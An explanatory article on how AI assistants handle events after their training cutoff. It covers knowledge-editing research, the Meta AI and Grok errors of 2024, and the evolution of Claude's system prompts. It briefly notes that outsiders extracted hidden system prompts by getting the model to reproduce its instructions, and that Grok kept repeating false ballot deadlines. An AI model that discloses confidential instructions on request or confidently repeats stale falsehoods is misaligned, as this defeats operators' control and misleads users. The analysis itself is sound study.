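# How AI assistants should handle events after their training cutoff, and when they should search

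## What a training cutoff is and what an assistant can do about it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies. The model's training data contains nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. People keep using the model for months or years after that date, while governments fall, companies release new software and legislatures amend laws. An assistant that relies only on its training will therefore sometimes give a stale answer, one that used to be correct but no longer is. Many assistants can now search the web, but they have to decide for each question whether to search.

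### How a model comes by its knowledge

Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of it and picks up facts in the process. A model that reliably completes "The chemical symbol for gold is" has in effect stored the symbol. Much of the text comes from the public web. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gathers web pages with a program called a crawler. The crawler skips pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA test, according to the system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. For the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic also lists private datasets and synthetic data that other models generated. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, partly through feedback from people and other AI systems. The model's stored knowledge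 is whatever it can say after both stages without looking anything up.

A model is more likely to get a fact wrong if the fact rarely appears in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining. The paper does not discuss cutoffs, but its result suggests why a model probably knows less about the last months before its cutoff. If a developer stops collecting text in August, people have had years to write about an old election but only a few weeks to write about a resignation in July.

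Developers could in principle keep adding new text to a finished model. But Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMLagBench*, a benchmark for locating where a model's knowledge ends, that major updates are rare because further training of a large model is often impractical and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new data damages what the model learned earlier. A model's knowledge therefore becomes more out of date the longer the model is in use. Anthropic's specification page for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a training data cutoff of August 2025, a release on 5 February 2026 and a retirement no sooner than 5 February 2027. The model was about six months behind at release and will be about eighteen months behind by its earliest possible retirement date.

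### Why someone has to tell the model the date

A finished model has no internal clock. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two tests to find which year a model treats as the present. One test gave the model a fragment such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the more likely next verb was past ("was") or present and future ("is", "will"). The first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely counted as the model's current year. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, that year was about ten months from the training cutoff on average.

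In the other test, researchers asked models what year it was. Two open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with training data up to December 2023, answered 2023 after the first step of post-training. When the researchers shifted every year in the post-training data by a fixed amount, the year the model reported shifted by the same amount. A model that isn't told the date will therefore place the present near its own cutoff, so all its facts will seem current.

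The usual remedy is the system prompt, text that the developer places before every conversation to give the model instructions and, in most cases, today's date. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page confirms that Claude's web and mobile apps supply the date this way. The apps' prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, so those companies have to supply the date themselves.

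Telling the model the date only partly works. van Adrichem and colleagues tested 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, by putting each in the system prompt. A small model trained with such prompts reported the right year 94.6% of the time, against 50.7% for a version without that training. The training barely changed the results of the verb test, in which the model's tenses matched the target year in 1.7% of cases. Larger models from the Qwen 3.5 family always named the right year, but the best of them shifted its tenses for only about half the targets. Many of those years were far-fetched, and completing a fragment is very different from answering a question about a prime minister. Still, a developer should not assume that a date in the prompt will by itself make a model treat its stored facts as old.

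### Two dates for one model

Claude Opus 4.6 has two cutoffs, and a user could easily see only one of them. Anthropic trained the model on data up to August 2025, according to its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The model's system prompt gives the end of May 2025 as the end of its reliable knowledge. These dates can both be correct because the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date, often earlier than the training cutoff, up to which the developer says the model's knowledge can be trusted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for a later model, defines it as the date "through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Opus 4.6 therefore has some knowledge of the summer of 2025, but it is incomplete. The model might know of a minister's appointment in June but not of the same minister's departure in August.

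The gap between the two dates varies. Anthropic lists February 2025 as the reliable date for Claude Haiku 4.5, five months before its training data ends, while both dates for Claude Fable 5.1 are June 2026. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only a "knowledge cutoff" of 30 April 2026. The developers report these dates themselves, and Pęzik and colleagues found that some models' measured cutoffs were well away from the stated ones.

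Strictly, a post-cutoff event is something that happened, or a fact that changed, after the training cutoff. But an assistant does better to judge how far to trust its memory by counting from the reliable date, because it is most likely to have incomplete information about the months between that date and the cutoff.

### Which questions go out of date

Some facts are fixed, such as the symbol for gold or the year of a battle. Other questions have answers that change over time, such as who holds an office, what something costs, what the law requires, or which version of a program is current. The training data also cannot contain anything about new events, such as an earthquake last week.

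Deciding whether a fact is fixed or changing takes some judgement. The annotators for *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), which sorts questions by whether their answers last, mostly treated a fact as settled if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. The answer to "Who is the president?" clearly didn't qualify. The largest known star was harder to classify, since it sounds like textbook material but the record had changed quite recently. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) use a finer scale of twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never do. They also point out that how often an answer changes can vary over time. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change several times a day during the Games and then not for years.

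Changing facts are the easiest to miss because a question about one may contain no clue that the answer has changed. When asked "Who is the finance minister?", the model already has a complete answer, which its training text may have repeated thousands of times. A question about a new event often does contain a clue, such as a date past the cutoff or an unfamiliar name, and the model has no ready answer.

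A user's question may depend on a recent change without mentioning it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The question did not mention dates or recent rules. The researchers estimated that the model's knowledge ended in October 2023, and the European Union made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024. The model's answer relied on older, less protective American workplace standards, did not mention the EU limit, and gave no sign of doubt.

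Models may struggle to spot such questions from their wording. Piryani and colleagues gave six open models 4,031 questions and asked them to classify each by how soon its answer was likely to change. Without examples, the models chose the right class for between 29% and 40% of the questions. The best result, from Google's Gemma 3 with a few worked examples, was 52%, or 79% counting neighbouring classes as correct. Some of the misses may reflect errors in the answer key, because another language model wrote the labels, and human annotators agreed with them on 76% of a sample. When given the same question in two contexts that called for different classes, Gemma got both right only 15% of the time.

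### The four things an assistant can do

An assistant can answer from memory, which takes no extra time or money. But if the fact has changed since the training cutoff, the assistant will give the old answer as confidently as a correct one, and the user can't tell the difference.

An assistant can answer with a dated caveat, such as "As of May 2025 the minister was X, and that may have changed." The user then knows how old the information is but still has to check whether it is current. Adding the same caveat to a fact that doesn't change, such as the chemical symbol for gold, wastes the user's attention.

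An assistant can look up later events with a web search tool, a function that the model calls while answering to receive search results and open pages. The results usually arrive as snippets, the short extracts shown in a list of search results, and the model may answer from those or read the pages themselves. Searching takes time and costs money. OpenAI charges a fee per call for search tools, and GPT-6 Astra's input price is $10 per million tokens (word fragments), so reading 20,000 tokens of web pages adds about 20 cents to the cost of an answer. Pęzik and colleagues warn that search results may be incomplete, so a search doesn't guarantee a current answer.

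The assistant can also tell the user to search. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer because the model does not know or nobody can know. It avoids a false statement but leaves the user to do all the work they had hoped to hand over. That is reasonable when the assistant has no search tool or the user has switched it off, as Claude's apps allow. Otherwise it is hard to defend, and Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 4.7 to use an available tool before asking the person to look something up.

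A developer can change what the assistant does with either a single-fact correction or a general rule. A single-fact correction is an instruction or edit that gives the model one new fact, such as who won an election. A general rule is an instruction or trained habit that covers all post-cutoff events without naming any of them.

### An illustrative calculation

Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence target, t, in the instructions of tests for language models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than t.

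The rule also works starting from the penalty. Suppose a wrong answer costs c points and p is the chance that the answer is right. Answering then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 requires confidence above 50%, a penalty of 3 requires 75%, and a penalty of 9 requires 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 beside the 75% target, but their own formula gives 3.)

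Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. When a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention, the best policy is always to guess, and they argue that developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess. Under that scoring, a remembered name is a very good guess even though it may be out of date.

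Suppose a public post changes hands every five years on average, and the cutoff was ten months ago. If a change is equally likely in any month, the chance of at least one since the cutoff is 1 − exp(−10/60), or about 15%. The name the model remembers then has about an 85% chance of still being right, assuming the model had it right in the first place. After twenty months, the chance of a change rises to 28%. For a program that gets a new version every three months on average, it is already 96% after ten months. Changes in real posts are less evenly spread. An elected president, for example, rarely leaves between elections, so a constant rate overstates the risk in a year without an election and understates it just after a vote.

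Searching has a cost too. Call it s, in the same points, so that s = 0.2 means the delay and expense use up a fifth of what a right answer is worth. Suppose for now that a search always finds the right answer. It then earns 1 − s. That beats abstaining whenever s is below 1, and it beats answering from memory whenever s is below (1 − p)(1 + c). For the post in the example:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Confidence needed to answer | Average score from memory | Search wins if it costs less than |
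|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.54 | 1.00 |

With a penalty of 1 or 3 points for a wrong answer, answering from memory scores better than abstaining, and a search that deducts few points scores better still. With a penalty of 9, giving the remembered name scores worse than abstaining, so a search only has to score better than abstaining to be worthwhile. For a question like the symbol for gold, if the model is 99.9% likely to be right and the penalty is 3, a search is worthwhile only if it deducts less than 0.004 points.

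Real searches sometimes fail. If a search leads to the right answer with probability q, it is better than answering from memory only when s is below (q − p)(1 + c). With q at 95% and a penalty of 3, the limit on s falls from 0.61 to 0.41. If q is lower than p, searching makes the answer worse even when s is zero.

The other two behaviours fit this scoring less well. A dated caveat probably lowers c, because a user who has read the warning is less likely to act on a wrong name. Sending the user away scores 0, but this leaves out the time they then spend searching for themselves.

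The weak point in all this is p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns in general terms that a confident response may be wrong, and changing facts are one reason. A model's confidence that someone holds an office largely reflects how consistently the training text paired that person's name with the office, and the text stops at the cutoff. If every article up to May 2025 named the same minister, the model will be as sure of that name the day after the minister resigns as it was the day before.

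The 15% has to come from today's date and an estimate of how often the post changes hands. A mistake in that estimate can reverse the decision. If the post really changes hands once a year, the chance of a change in ten months is 57%. At a penalty of 3, an assistant that assumed a change every five years would answer from memory, with a name that was more likely wrong than right.

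## Correcting one fact at a time: Meta AI in 2024 and experiments on editing models

A developer that knows a fact has changed can give the model the new fact, or stop the assistant from answering questions about it, rather than leave the model to estimate the chance of a change. Meta and the social media platform X both intervened manually in the summer of 2024, after two sudden events in the US presidential campaign. Researchers had also been trying to change facts inside the model itself.

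### Meta AI and Grok in the summer of 2024

A gunman wounded Donald Trump at a campaign rally on 13 July 2024. One person at the rally died and two more went to hospital, according to Business Insider. To avoid giving wrong answers, Meta programmed its assistant, Meta AI, not to answer questions about the shooting. Users who asked got a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information. Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president of global policy, explained the decision later that month in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024). He wrote that the shooting happened after the model was trained and that early public reports were confused, with some claiming that nobody had tried to kill Trump.

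Despite the block, Meta AI still gave wrong answers in what Kaplan called a small number of cases, and some of them asserted that the shooting had not happened. Meta also kept the block in place too long. Kaplan wrote that the company had since updated the answers but "should have done this sooner". Cercone and Swann (2024) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that some social media users accused Meta AI of hiding information about the attempt. Kaplan denied any bias but accepted that people could get that impression. When an assistant won't discuss one event in a campaign, few users will think of its training cutoff as the reason.

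Eight days after the shooting, Joe Biden left the race. Within hours people were sharing a post from Grok, X's chatbot, that wrongly listed nine states as past their ballot deadlines. All nine still allowed changes to the candidates. Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but copies of the post reached millions of people, and Grok kept repeating the claim until 31 July. On 5 August, the chief election officials of five of the states complained in a letter to X's owner, Elon Musk (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024).

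The officials also wanted X to send anyone who asked about US elections to CanIVote.org, as ChatGPT already did. Their national association runs that site. X chose the government site Vote.gov instead. Fernando (2024) reported the change on 26 August. Grok now recommended Vote.gov before listing its answers to election questions, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn*.

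Unlike Meta's block, which covered one event, X's notice covered a whole class of questions, so it would also appear above an answer that nobody at X had checked, such as one about postal voting. But Grok still answered below the notice, and its answers could be wrong. Correcting a single fact might not have helped much, because the new event was Biden's withdrawal and the error was about deadlines. Telling Grok that Biden had withdrawn would probably have left its list of nine states unchanged. Anthropic did use a single-fact correction when it wrote the result of the 2024 presidential election into Claude's system prompt.

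### How an edit changes one stored fact

Changing a fact inside a model is called knowledge editing. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "France, capital, Paris". An edit replaces the object and should leave unrelated facts unchanged. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the most widely tested methods.

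ROME treats one matrix inside the model, W, as a memory. By the time the model has read the subject's name, its earlier layers have turned the name into a list of numbers called the key. Multiplying the key by W gives another list, the value, which influences the words the model produces next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of model, sets out the steps:

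1. Record the key k* at the last word fragment of the subject's name.
2. Search for a value v* that would make the model produce the new object.
3. Add a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k* ≈ v*.

Δ has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. In the simplest version, Δ = (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, where the row uᵀ satisfies uᵀk* = 1. For any other key k, the output of W then changes by uᵀk times the change made for k*. A question whose key gives uᵀk = 0.9 therefore gets nine tenths of the change even if its answer should stay the same, while a question whose key gives zero gets none of it, even if its answer follows logically from the new fact.

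An edit can therefore change facts it should leave alone and fail to change related facts that it should. The original paper acknowledged a simple case of the second problem. Changing the landmark a model names for Seattle does not change the city it names for the Space Needle, so a full correction takes two edits. The paper also presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them on a large scale.

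### What else changes when a prime minister does

Suppose that Berg replaces Dahl as prime minister of some country. The new fact fits in one sentence, but it affects many answers:

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Who is prime minister? | Dahl | Berg |
| Who is the prime minister's spouse? | Dahl's spouse | Berg's spouse |
| Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Dahl's party | Berg's party |
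| Who was the previous prime minister? | Dahl's predecessor | Dahl |
| What office does Berg hold? | Berg's old post | Prime minister |
| Who is Berg married to? | Berg's spouse | No change |
| What is the country's capital? | The capital | No change |

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits with questions about related facts. Some questions need two steps, like the one about the prime minister's spouse, where the model must find the new prime minister and then recall whom that person married. The answers to others follow from the edit by a logical rule, as Berg's new office does. The benchmark also checks whether an edit carries over to other names for the same subject, and whether facts that should stay the same do.

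The sentence "Berg is now prime minister" doesn't specify which party is in government. If Dahl resigned and a party colleague took over, the same party is still in government, but if Dahl lost an election, it probably isn't. The finance minister may have changed too. And if Berg was obscure before the training cutoff, the model may never have learned who Berg's spouse is, so editing the fact of who is prime minister couldn't produce the spouse's name.

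Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only follow-up questions whose underlying facts the model had known before the edit. ROME and two other methods still averaged between 38% and 66% correct, depending on the model and the set of facts. Models had particular trouble with the logical consequences of edits about well-known subjects. After editing with ROME, GPT-J, an open model from 2021, got 53.8% of these consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for subjects with heavily read Wikipedia pages, a group that probably includes a serving prime minister.

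The best results came from a much simpler method, which left the model unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On Meta's first LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The remaining errors were also less harmful. In 200 failures with the fact in the prompt, the model abstained 71% of the time and gave the old answer 11% of the time. With ROME, it abstained in 45% of failures and gave the old answer in 20.5%, and the rest were other wrong answers or unrelated text.

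### Newer editing methods

Since 2023, editing methods have become very good at changing the requested fact but only somewhat better at updating the facts that follow from it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 839 edits from RippleEdits. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a method called AlphaEdit made the requested change 99.2% of the time but got only 60.5% of the logical consequences right. The paper's own method plans each edit together with its neighbouring facts and cancels edits that look likely to fail. It got 72.1% of the consequences right but made the requested change slightly less often, 96.2% of the time.

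Damage to other facts may be the bigger problem. In a separate analysis of five older methods on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues tested facts that an edit should not have changed. On average, the model went from a right answer to a wrong one on 65% of them. A developer who used such a method to correct the model's answer about a country's prime minister could easily make its answers about the president wrong.

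Even the high scores on direct questions partly reflect lenient tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that many earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors after that point. The researchers edited an older Llama model on questions it had got wrong and then let it answer normally. The average success rate across six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. When they made 1,000 edits one after another, as a developer keeping a model current would have to, the average fell to about 10%.

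*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds a test with negated questions. A model that has really learned that Berg is prime minister should not answer "Berg" when asked who is not prime minister. The paper concludes that most of the apparent gains from editing come from shortcuts that push the model towards the new answer whatever the question means.

A model can be argued out of a fact given in its prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B several kinds of false facts, including invented accounts of events after its cutoff. With the fact in the system prompt, the model used it in related tasks such as writing code or making estimates, but often gave it up when another model argued against it over four turns. AlphaEdit did poorly in nearly every test. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true worked best, and the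 model then usually defended the fact when challenged. Giving up these facts was arguably the right response, since they were false, but a user who insists Dahl is still in office might also talk an assistant out of a true correction.

### Forty-one invented events

Real news is hard to use in these experiments because it soon enters the training data of newer models, which can then already answer the questions. False versions of old facts conflict with everything else a model has learned. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, avoid both problems by inventing 41 events set between 2030 and 2035. Most are natural disasters, and the others include a football World Cup, a British general election, an economic crisis and several new cities. A language model drafted the events, and people checked them for contradictions,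 such as two typhoons in the same place at once. The work took about 350 hours.

The main experiment added 542 facts from 29 events to three small open models and tested them with 1,314 questions. Some questions asked for one new fact, some required linking about three facts, and others asked about consequences the facts did not state, such as what happened to jobs in a region after a disaster. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

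| Method | All questions | One fact | Chain of facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, the best of four editing methods | 9% | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| 32 relevant facts in the prompt | 64% | 96% | 44% | 41% |
| Synapse | 74% | 88% | 44% | 84% |
| Synapse with 10 facts in the prompt | 80% | 99% | 55% | 77% |

ROME scored 8% and AlphaEdit 2%. The edited models often produced incoherent text, probably because the methods adjust links between things a model learned in training, and most of the people and storms in these events were new to it. Zheng and colleagues also tested systems that look up facts step by step in a store of new knowledge. These averaged 17% and abstained on 73% of questions, sometimes even when given the relevant facts.

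Synapse is the paper's own training method. A larger model, GPT-4.1, writes news articles about each event. The smaller model trains on these articles, then on pairs of good and bad answers. For a fact it should now know, the bad answer may be out of date, invented, or an unnecessary "I don't know". Across the three models, Synapse scored about 14 points higher than putting facts in the prompt. For Llama, nearly all of the gain came from questions about consequences. Synapse did no better than prompting on chains of facts and did worse on single facts, especially exact numbers such as wind speeds.

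Unlike the main experiment, a larger one with 1,536 facts included elections. On the election questions, Llama scored 58% with facts in the prompt, 74% with Synapse and 77% with Synapse plus ten facts. These questions are the closest in the study to the prime minister example, although all the party leaders were fictional and the model had no old information about them.

### Training a model to say it does not know

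A model that has just learned about the 2034 World Cup may start to invent details about the 2038 one. Zheng and colleagues therefore included questions that the model should decline. Some asked for details that none of the facts supplied, such as the temperature on the day of a disaster. Others asked about further invented events that appeared nowhere in the training facts, and for these the right answer depended on the date:

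- For an event between 2030 and 2035, the model should reply that it has no record of it.
- For an event from 2036 onwards, the model should reply that the event falls after its knowledge cutoff of December 2035.

In both cases, the bad answer was confidently made up. The reply about the cutoff is a general rule, while the reply about having no record covers gaps in the model's knowledge from before its cutoff.

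The researchers tested this with 258 unanswerable questions. The original Llama declined 81% of them. After training on the event material it declined 69%, and adding general training data brought the figure to 83%. The rate rose from 67% to 75% for Google's Gemma 3 but fell from 77% to 66% for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Each score combines all types of unanswerable question, so it's unclear how well the models learned the rule about the cutoff date.

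Further tests with 150 facts show that a model can easily lose the habit of declining unanswerable questions when it is trained on new facts. Llama declined 83% of these questions before training but only 1.4% after training on the news articles alone. One mix of training data produced the highest accuracy on the new facts, about 90%, but the resulting model declined just 3% of the unanswerable questions. A developer who measured only accuracy would have chosen that model. Raising the share of abstention examples from 10% to 50% increased abstention by nearly 53% and reduced accuracy by only 6.2%.

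Writing the training material for 542 facts and training the model on it took about 26 hours, which is too slow for the first day of a news story. Training also made the model less sure of the right answer for 69% of the 151 historical facts that the researchers checked, all of which it had known well. The researchers added each set of facts only once, so the study does not show what happens after months of repeated updates. They also removed contradictions from their training material, but real news contains them.

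### When a single-fact correction is worth making

A correction in the prompt works well for a simple question that many people are asking. With the facts in the prompt, the three models in the Parallel Universes study answered 91% of single-fact questions correctly. A developer can add a sentence about an election result within minutes of the announcement. A correction also helps when the assistant has no search tool, or when the first search results are as confused as they were after the Trump shooting.

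Putting facts in the prompt works much less well for questions about their consequences. The models answered 33% of these correctly and abstained on 44%, which leaves about 23% wrong. Under the earlier scoring rule, which subtracts 3 for a wrong answer, the average score is 0.33 − 3 × 0.23, or about −0.4, so an assistant would do better by declining all of these questions and scoring 0. Single-fact questions score at least 0.6 under the same rule. The case for corrections on high-stakes subjects therefore holds for questions like "Who won?" but fails for many follow-up questions. These were small models, and the largest ones may draw consequences much better, but the difference between the two kinds of question was large in all three.

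The number of changes is another limit. If about 200 countries each change their head of government every five years on average, that makes 40 corrections a year, before counting ministers, laws, prices and software. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) drew 500,000 question-and-answer pairs from six months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Retrieving these facts when needed, or training the model further on them, could work better than editing the model. A developer also can't keep adding corrections to the prompt without losing accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama all 542 facts instead of the 32 most relevant, overall accuracy fell only slightly, but accuracy on the facts' consequences dropped from 41% to 29%.

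Single-fact corrections are therefore best kept for a short list of questions that are very common or where a wrong answer would do serious harm, such as who won a national election or how to vote in one. Someone has to notice each error first, and Grok repeated the false ballot deadlines for ten days. Someone also has to remove each correction when it goes out of date, because a line naming Berg as prime minister will produce stale answers once Berg leaves office.

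## Claude's system prompts: from stated facts to a general rule

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps and keeps the old versions online, so anyone can see which facts it has told each model and when it stopped. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) praises the company for this in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* and keeps a copy that shows each change line by line. Since 2024 Anthropic has relied increasingly on a general rule for post-cutoff events, though it still states a few individual facts and has added some new ones.

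### From one sentence to a passage

The first prompts in the archive date from July 2024 and are short. *evolution of claude system prompts*, a history of the prompts, describes the one for Claude 3 Haiku as a single sentence. In the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told the model that its knowledge was last updated in April 2024 and that it should answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone from today.

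By late 2025 this had grown into a passage of its own. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) contains six versions of the prompt for one small, fast model, dated from 15 October 2025 to 9 November 2026. In the first, Claude "can't know either way" about events after its cutoff. Five weeks later Anthropic changed this to "often can't know". The new wording was more accurate, because Haiku 4.5's training data runs for months past the reliable cutoff in its prompt and the model knows about some later events.

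Anthropic made a similar change to its product information. In November 2025 it still told Haiku 4.5 that there were no Anthropic products beyond the ones listed, which would become false with the next launch. In January 2026 it replaced that line with a statement that Claude doesn't know other details, because they may have changed since the prompt was last edited.

The cutoff passage was longest in early 2026, when the version for Claude Opus 4.6 had about 250 words and mentioned web search four times. The version Anthropic wrote for Claude Opus 5 in the summer has nearly the same content in about 140 words.

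### The election paragraph

Some of the prompts also contain a single-fact correction, which states that Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris in November 2024, took office on 20 January 2025 and is the current president. Under these prompts, Claude should mention this only when it is relevant.

| Model | Prompt date | Stated cutoff | Election paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 July 2024 | April 2024 | No (before the vote) |
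| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | End of January 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 January 2026 | End of May 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | End of May 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | Beginning of August 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | End of January 2026 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | End of June 2026 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 November 2026 | End of January 2025 | Yes |
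| Claude Opus 5 | 9 November 2026 | End of May 2026 | No |

Both models whose system prompts include the paragraph have stated cutoffs after the election. Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge should extend just past the inauguration, and Opus 4.6's should include more than four months of Trump's second term. So Anthropic was correcting both models on something their training data should already have covered.

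Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and attributed the paragraph's disappearance to the newer model's later cutoff. That explanation fits those two models. It also fits Haiku 4.5, which has the oldest cutoff of the Claude 4.5 and later models in the table and whose prompt still has the paragraph. But it can't explain Opus 4.5, which has the same stated cutoff as Opus 4.6. Anthropic left the paragraph out of the Opus 4.5 prompt on 18 January and put it into the Opus 4.6 prompt eighteen days later.

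The paragraph may be a leftover. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a cutoff at the end of October 2024, a few days before the vote. A model with that cutoff could not have known who won. If Anthropic first wrote the paragraph for such a model and then reused old prompts as starting points, it could easily have remained in some prompts but not others.

Or Anthropic may have found that particular models got the president wrong. Training text that stops in the middle of 2025 contains a few months of articles about Trump's second term and four years of articles that call Joe Biden the president. It also contains many articles rejecting Trump's claim to have won in 2020. A model trained on this text could still tend to name Biden. The prompts alone can't show which explanation is right, but if models did make this mistake, they can't be relied on to get events shortly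 before their stated cutoff right.

### The general rule, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of that model's page, includes the English text of the prompt dated 9 November 2026. The prompt's passage on the training cutoff contains the current version of the general rule.

Claude should answer as a highly informed person in May 2026 would if talking to someone from today's date, which the app fills in. This gives the model both its training cutoff and the current date. An informed person who learned that six months had passed would expect new software versions and perhaps a new minister. The comparison fails for the last months before the cutoff, because a well-informed person knows the most recent news best, while a model may have seen relatively little text about it. The role could also lead a model to describe an event from the summer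 of 2026 as still to come when it has already happened.

Willison points out that the date appears only once in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a few lines from the end. He thinks this placement makes sense for caching, which reuses the processed opening of a prompt across conversations. A date near the top would prevent this reuse whenever it changed.

For current news, such as who holds an office, Claude should give the latest information it has, add that it may be out of date and point to web search. The old answer is often still right, so it is usually worth giving. But the rule doesn't tell Claude to adjust the warning to the risk. In early November 2026, Opus 5's stated cutoff was about five months old and Haiku 4.5's about 21 months old. If a post changes hands every five years on average, the chance that the remembered name is out of date is about 8% for Opus 5 and 30% for Haiku 4.5, yet both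 models could give the same warning. The rule also allows Claude to give the date of its information but doesn't require it, although "this was true in January 2025" is much more useful than "this may be outdated".

Claude should also neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify without search. This is probably the most valuable clause, because it targets the mistake Meta AI made when it said the Trump shooting had not happened. It also discourages Claude from agreeing with a user who invents an event. The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 severely tested this neutrality.

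Neutrality can mislead users when a claim is false and the model has good grounds to doubt it. Suppose a user writes that a vaccine in use for thirty years was found last week to contain microchips. Claude can't check last week's news, but it should use what it already knows about vaccines. Saying only that it can neither confirm nor deny the report would make the claim seem more credible than it is. The wording covers only claims that Claude can't verify, so it allows a better answer, but Claude has to recognize that it does.

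Suggesting web search is good advice when search is off, because it gives the user a way to get the current answer. In the longer version, Anthropic tells Claude to let people know they can turn search on, and explains that Claude should neither agree nor disagree because search may be off. When search is on, the same clause would have Claude ask the user to run a search it could run itself. The Opus 4.7 prompt of April 2026 has this problem, because its cutoff passage repeatedly directs the person to web search despite the instruction elsewhere to use an available tool first.

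Finally, Claude should mention its cutoff only when it is relevant. Otherwise users would read the same warning below answers about algebra and learn to ignore it. But a model following this clause first has to recognise that its cutoff is relevant, so it could leave out the warning when users need it, as with a question like the one about lead in factory workers' blood.

By contrast, the last sentence of the passage instructs Claude to tell the user wherever its knowledge could be superseded and direct them to web search. Read literally, that covers almost everything except mathematics and settled history. A cautious model could follow this instruction and warn constantly, while a less cautious one could follow the clause on relevance and hardly warn at all.

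For Fable 5.1, Anthropic extended the rule beyond recent events. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of the page, includes a prompt that requires Claude to say so when it states a web address, figure, name or other fact that it can't verify. If it has no real basis for one, it should admit that it doesn't know. These instructions cover invented details in general, but they also help with post-cutoff events, because it is easy to make up details about an unfamiliar recent event.

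Users may see more than one cutoff in a single conversation because they can switch models partway through. Anthropic now warns Claude that earlier messages with a different cutoff may still be accurate. Someone who switched from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5 would see the stated date change by sixteen months.

### The search instruction missing from the archive

Prompts that outsiders have extracted from the app, by getting the model to reproduce its own instructions, require more searching than the published passage suggests, which reads as if Claude will usually answer from memory. *Claude Opus 4.7* compares text extracted on 17 April 2026 with an earlier Sonnet 4.6 prompt and finds a new section called "search_first" at the top of the behaviour instructions. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, a comparison of later prompts, reproduces the wording. Under this section,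 Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as who holds a role, what something costs or whether a law still applies. The section also includes the sentence "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search."

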